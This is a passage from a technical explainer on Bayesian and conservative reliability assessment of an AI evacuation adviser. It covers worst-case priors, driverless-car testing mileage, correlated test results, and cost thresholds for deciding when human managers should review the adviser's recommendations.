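| Stated belief about F | Worst-case mean before any evacuations | Worst-case mean after eight clean ones | Worst-case 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
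| 80% sure that $p$ ≤ 4% | 23.2% | 4.95% | 21% |
| 80% sure that $p$ ≤ 6% | 24.8% | 6.9% | 23% |
| 80% sure that $p$ ≤ 8.5% | 26.8% | 9.4% | 25% |
| 95% sure that $p$ ≤ 6% | 10.7% | 6.2% | 6% |

The upper bounds in the first three rows are all well above the 8% from full pooling but below the 31% from the record alone. No clean record, however long, can bring the mean below the limit in the stated belief, because the assessor has not said how the probability is spread below that limit. Bishop and colleagues accept that a real expert would find this too conservative. They suggest that the expert state a second belief, such as a small probability that the system has no faults at all. That second belief might suit a simple shutdown system, but this adviser has made errors in all five routine categories.

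An assessor also can't reuse a worst-case prior for a different question. If the centre used the prior that maximises the mean to calculate its confidence that $p$ is below 10%, it would get 92% instead of 85%. Zhao and colleagues warn that this kind of mistake always makes the result too optimistic.

### How many miles must a driverless car travel?

Zhao and colleagues applied their theorem to autonomous vehicles. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A RAND Corporation study had calculated that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe, a figure that matches the rule of three.

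In the CBI version, the developer aims for a car 100 times as safe as a human driver, and the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that it has succeeded. Solving the formula above for $n$, with $c$ as the required confidence, gives approximately

$$n \approx \frac{1}{b-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right).$$

The car then needs 69 million miles. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the car needs 476 million, so a conservative method can require either more or less testing than the classical one. The requirement also grows as the claim gets closer to the engineering goal. In the emergency centre's case, the assessor is 80% confident before testing that $p$ is at most 6%. Reaching 95% confidence that $p$ is at most 20% then takes 10 clean evacuations, compared with 14 by the classical method. For a limit of 10%, it takes 36, compared with 29.

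The saving of about 200 million miles comes entirely from the 90% prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. It is hard to think of an equivalent for advice from a language model.

A single failure changes the results drastically. To show that a car has fewer than 4.12 fatal events per billion miles after one fatality, a flat prior requires 1.15 billion miles and CBI 3.88 billion. With 43 fatalities and a limit of 8.72 per billion, the figures are 6.4 billion and 79 billion. (Zhao and colleagues also list lower classical figures, of 243 million and 4.97 billion miles, but these appear to be for the weaker claim that the car is safer than a human driver. For the same claims, the exact classical calculation gives nearly the same mileage as the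 flat prior.)

The CBI figures after a failure also depend on an assumed floor under the failure rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one fatal event in $10^{15}$ miles. After a fatality, the least favourable prior moves the assessor's 90% down to this floor, because a nearly perfect car would be the least likely to have had the accident. Raising the floor to one in $10^{12}$ would cut the 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion, while no mileage would be enough without a floor.

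The same would happen to the emergency centre. If the ninth recommendation were wrong and the centre had set no floor, its worst-case confidence that $p$ is below 10% would fall from 85% to zero. With a floor of 1%, it would fall to 46%.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that even a floor may not be enough when the assessor knows what kind of failure occurred. They consider a safety monitor that can brake needlessly or fail to brake. If the log records only that a failure happened, a long enough run of successes restores the assessor's confidence. If it records the type of failure, no run of successes does, however long, unless the assessor has set a separate floor for each type. Without separate floors, the prior can treat one type as impossible for a good monitor. The assessor with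 the vaguer log regains confidence only because they can't see the problem, and Salako and Muhammad warn that using such data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. The emergency centre should therefore record whether an error was a missed evacuation or a needless one.

Zhao and colleagues also consider moving the car to a new city, or replacing it with a new version, after 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% confident that the car will be no less safe after the change, the car needs another 19 million clean miles to support the same claim. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than it needed originally, because the assessor's strong belief about the engineering goal applied only to the original city and doesn't carry over to the new one, where the assessor has a weaker belief that the car is no less safe. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After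 Context Changes* (2026) with 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, increasing the old record from zero to 1,000 clean scenarios raises the worst-case confidence only from 84% to 90%, where it levels off.

### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

All these results assume that judgments are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. They use a model with two unknowns, the failure probability $p$ and the probability $\lambda$ that one failure is immediately followed by another. The probability of $n$ clean judgments is

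$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda = p$, the judgments are independent and the probability of a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. If $\lambda = 1$, every judgment has the same result as the first, so that probability is $1-p$ however large $n$ is.

A long clean record can't count against perfect correlation, but it does count against any fixed failure rate above zero with independent judgments. Suppose the centre is again 80% confident that $p$ is at most 6%, but gives a 5% probability to judgments being positively correlated. The least favourable prior gives that 5% to an adviser with a failure rate just above 10% and perfectly correlated results. The centre's confidence that $p$ is below 10% then changes as follows:

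| Clean evacuations | Confidence if judgments are independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 82% |
| 20 | 91% | 79% |
| 50 | 97% | 44% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 4% |

With these numbers, confidence peaks at eight evacuations. An adviser that fails 6% of the time has a 0.2% chance of getting 100 in a row right, so the correlated explanation, which began with 5% of the probability, ends up with nearly all of it.

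Part of this decline comes from placing the whole 80% at exactly 6%, when 100 clean evacuations would reasonably suggest a failure rate well below that. But Salako and Zhao got the same rise and fall with complete Beta priors for the failure rate, each with a mean of one in 10,000, when the assessor gave a 5% probability to positive correlation. A Beta prior gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, so a long enough clean record favours correlation as the explanation. The fall came latest under the prior that gave the most initial confidence in the system.

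Salako and Zhao suggest two ordinary ways that something like perfect correlation could arise. The test cases might all be easy, or the people or programs marking the answers might miss errors. A panel that approved every recommendation would give the adviser a clean record however many cases it reviewed.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how much a small doubt about independence can matter. In one example with 100,000 tests and no failures, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is about 0.005% if the assessor is sure that the tests are independent. Allowing a 0.35% probability of positive correlation raises the bound to 10%.

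They also found that confidence no longer falls to zero if the system might be completely free of faults, because a clean record then supports that explanation as well as the correlated one. If the centre's 80% were its confidence that the adviser is perfect, its confidence that $p$ is below 10% would level off at about 95%.

A few isolated failures can also help by ruling out perfect correlation, under which the system would either always succeed or always fail. Once the record contains both results, a long enough run of successes can bring confidence close to 100%. But if the assessor thought positive correlation was at least as likely as the system meeting its goal, the worst-case confidence after isolated failures is zero, and more testing can't raise it.

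The centre could deal with one source of this doubt without waiting for another flood, by slipping a few deliberately bad evacuation recommendations into the cases the panel marks and seeing whether the panel rejects them.

### Predicting the next twenty judgments

The adviser has about a 55% chance of getting all of its next 20 evacuations right under the pooled posterior Beta(2, 56), but only 9/29, or about 31%, under the uniform prior with no pooling.

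Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out the worst case for this prediction in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and assigns each a probability. The least favourable prior then puts each interval's probability at a single point. Most of these points are at the ends of their intervals, and the others come from an equation that a computer solves quickly.

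With 80% of the probability on values of $p$ below 6% and 20% on values above it, the adviser's worst-case chance of 20 correct evacuations is 26%. This is lower than the 31% under the uniform prior, which allows for values of $p$ well below 6%. If the centre adds that it is 25% confident that $p$ is below 2%, which is also roughly what Beta(2, 48) implies, the worst case rises to 39%. As the assessor divides the range of $p$ more finely, the worst-case chance approaches the chance calculated from the complete prior.

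An assessor who doesn't trust the exact shape of a prior can need far more evidence. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, software must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. An assessor with a uniform prior needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where the intervals begin and end. After one failure, the requirement is about 9,200 demands with the full uniform prior and between 52,000 and 63,000 with only the three probabilities.

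With only two intervals, a single failure permanently reduces the worst-case prediction to zero. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative. They argue that the zero shows the assessor's stated beliefs are too weak to rule out a system that almost always fails. That is fair as a point of logic, but hardly anyone would believe a system was that bad after seeing thousands of successes, so a zero is better read as a sign that the assessor should state more beliefs.

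### Whether to rely on the adviser

The centre ultimately has to decide whether to follow the adviser's recommendations directly or have its managers review each one. Let $C$ be the cost of a wrong recommendation that nobody catches, and $c$ the cost of a review. Assume for now that review catches every error. Relying on the adviser has an expected cost of $pC$, and review costs $c$, so the centre should rely on the adviser alone only if

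$$p\,C < c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{c}{C}.$$

When $p$ is uncertain, the rule replaces it with its posterior mean, not its 95% upper bound, because the expected cost is proportional to $p$.

If an error costs 20 and a review costs 1, the centre should review when the probability of error is above 5%. With the pooled estimate of 3.4%, relying on the adviser has an expected cost of 0.69, which is less than the cost of a review, so the centre should rely on it. With the unpooled estimate of 10%, the expected cost is 2, and the centre should review. The adviser's record is the same in both calculations, so the decision depends on whether the centre pools.

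The rule is one of a family that dates back to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that such a rule needs only which side of the threshold the probability is on, not its exact value. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) similarly points out that choosing the wrong way to combine two reports on whether an AI's answer is faulty does harm only when it leads to a different action.

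The choice between 3.4% and 10% therefore matters only if an error is between 10 and 29 times as bad as a review. Below 10, the centre should rely on the adviser with either estimate, and above 29 it should review with either. For evacuating a city, the ratio is probably far above 29, so the argument over pooling doesn't affect this decision. If an error is 1,000 times as bad as a review, the threshold is 0.1%. The estimate would fall below that after 999 clean evacuations with the uniform prior, but only after 1,951 with the pooled prior, because the pooled prior is concentrated on failure rates of a few percent. A ratio near 20 is plausible only if review is itself harmful, for example because the roads may flood while the managers deliberate.

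The rule changes if reviewers make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes the probability $r$ that a decision is still wrong after review. Review then costs $c + rC$, and the centre should rely on the adviser if

$$p < \frac{c}{C} + r.$$

If 2% of the managers' final decisions are wrong, the threshold rises from 5% to 7%. With 80% confidence that $p$ is at most 6%, the worst-case mean is 6.9%, which would then be just low enough to justify relying on the adviser.

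Some errors can also do more harm than others. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that the threshold for review should then depend on what the AI recommends. Suppose the harm from wrongly staying is 50 and the harm from leaving needlessly is 5. The thresholds are 2% for advice to stay and 20% for advice to leave. If the failure probability is the same for both kinds of advice, whether 3.4% or 10%, the centre should review advice to stay and accept advice to leave. However, we can't tell from the eight evacuations whether it is the same.

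A centre that doesn't trust any single prior could decide by the worst case. Salako and Muhammad note that accepting or rejecting software in this way is a special case of Γ-maximin, which chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result. With a cost ratio of 20 and a worst-case mean of 6.9%, the centre would choose review. Relying on the adviser would require a stronger belief, such as 80% confidence that $p$ is at most 4%. Even someone who fully accepts the pooled prior couldn't claim that much confidence, because the prior gives only a 59% probability that $p$ is at most 4%.

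### What an assessor should report

If an assessor reported only the 3.4%, readers couldn't tell that the recommendation reverses without pooling. Reporting both estimates lets readers who weigh errors differently see whether the gap matters to them. The report should also give the prior strength, so that readers can see how little of the 3.4% comes from the evacuations.

The assessor can find which assumption the decision depends on by changing one input at a time until the recommendation reverses. At a cost ratio of 20, this happens when the estimated failure rate reaches 5%. Changing the prior strength cannot raise the estimate that far, because with the prior mean held at 4%, a clean record always gives an estimate below 4%. Raising the prior mean $\mu$ can, since the estimate for F is $50\mu/58$, which reaches 5% at $\mu = 5.8\%$. The centre can therefore rely on the adviser only if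 it expects the failure rate on evacuations to be less than about 1.45 times the routine average. A doubling, the smallest increase considered earlier, would reverse the decision, as would a shift between testing and use that raised the odds of failure by half.

The assessor can do the same with the probability that evacuations don't belong with the routine categories. If evacuations would have a uniform prior as a separate category, the centre should rely on the adviser unless that probability was above 67% before the centre saw the eight evacuations. With the worried manager's prior, Beta(3, 17), the limit is 38%.

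A short report might read:

The adviser made no errors in eight scored evacuations. If we assume evacuations resemble the five routine categories and give that prior the weight of 50 judgments, its estimated failure probability is 3.4%. If we ignore those categories, the estimate is 10%. If an error costs 20 times as much as a review, then with the same prior weight we should use the adviser without review only if its expected failure rate on evacuations, before these eight cases, was below 5.8%.

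Salako and Muhammad likewise recommend a sensitivity analysis when the evidence supports noticeably different prior beliefs. If the decision depends on an error-free run rather than an average cost, the report should also give the chances of no errors in the next 20 judgments, 55% and 31%. A centre that required at least an even chance of no errors would again reach opposite decisions with and without pooling.

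### When another scored case is worth its cost

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as how much it reduces the expected loss of someone who uses it as well as possible. Another scored evacuation therefore has no value if the centre would make the same decision whatever the result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company that received evaluation results every fortnight but updated its production system only three times in five months. More frequent results might have made little difference there.

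Suppose the centre fully accepts the pooled estimate and relies on the adviser. If the next scored evacuation is correct, it carries on. If it is wrong, the estimate rises to 3/59, or 5.1%, and the centre switches to review. The chance of an error is 3.4%, and switching then saves 20 × 5.08% − 1, or about 0.017, on each later evacuation. The expected saving is

$$0.034 \times 0.017 \approx 0.0006$$

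of a review per later evacuation. If scoring a case costs as much as a review, it pays for itself only if the centre expects about 1,700 more evacuations.

A centre that doesn't pool already reviews the adviser's recommendations, and one more correct recommendation lowers its estimate of the adviser's error rate only from 10% to 9.1%. Getting below 5% would take 11 correct recommendations in a row, which has a 45% chance of happening. But the centre doesn't have to score those cases separately, because each review also shows whether the adviser was right. A centre that relies on the adviser doesn't learn this unless it deliberately scores cases. This is a reason to begin with review when the two estimates disagree.

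Suppose the centre thinks, after seeing the record, that the pooled and unpooled estimates are equally likely to be right. Their average is 6.7%, so it reviews. One more scored evacuation can't change that decision, and four correct ones in a row would barely bring the average below 5%. A study that settled whether evacuations resemble the routine categories would be worth more. It would have an even chance of supporting pooling, which would let the centre stop reviewing and save the equivalent of 0.31 reviews per evacuation. The study's expected value is therefore about 0.16 reviews per evacuation, or about three reviews over the next 20 evacuations.

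That is an upper limit, because no real study would settle the question completely. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026) likewise recommends measuring next whatever could reverse a choice between language models. Testing the adviser on the higher-stakes versions of routine cases suggested earlier would be a good start, since it could show whether the failure rate rises by more than the 45% needed to change the decision.
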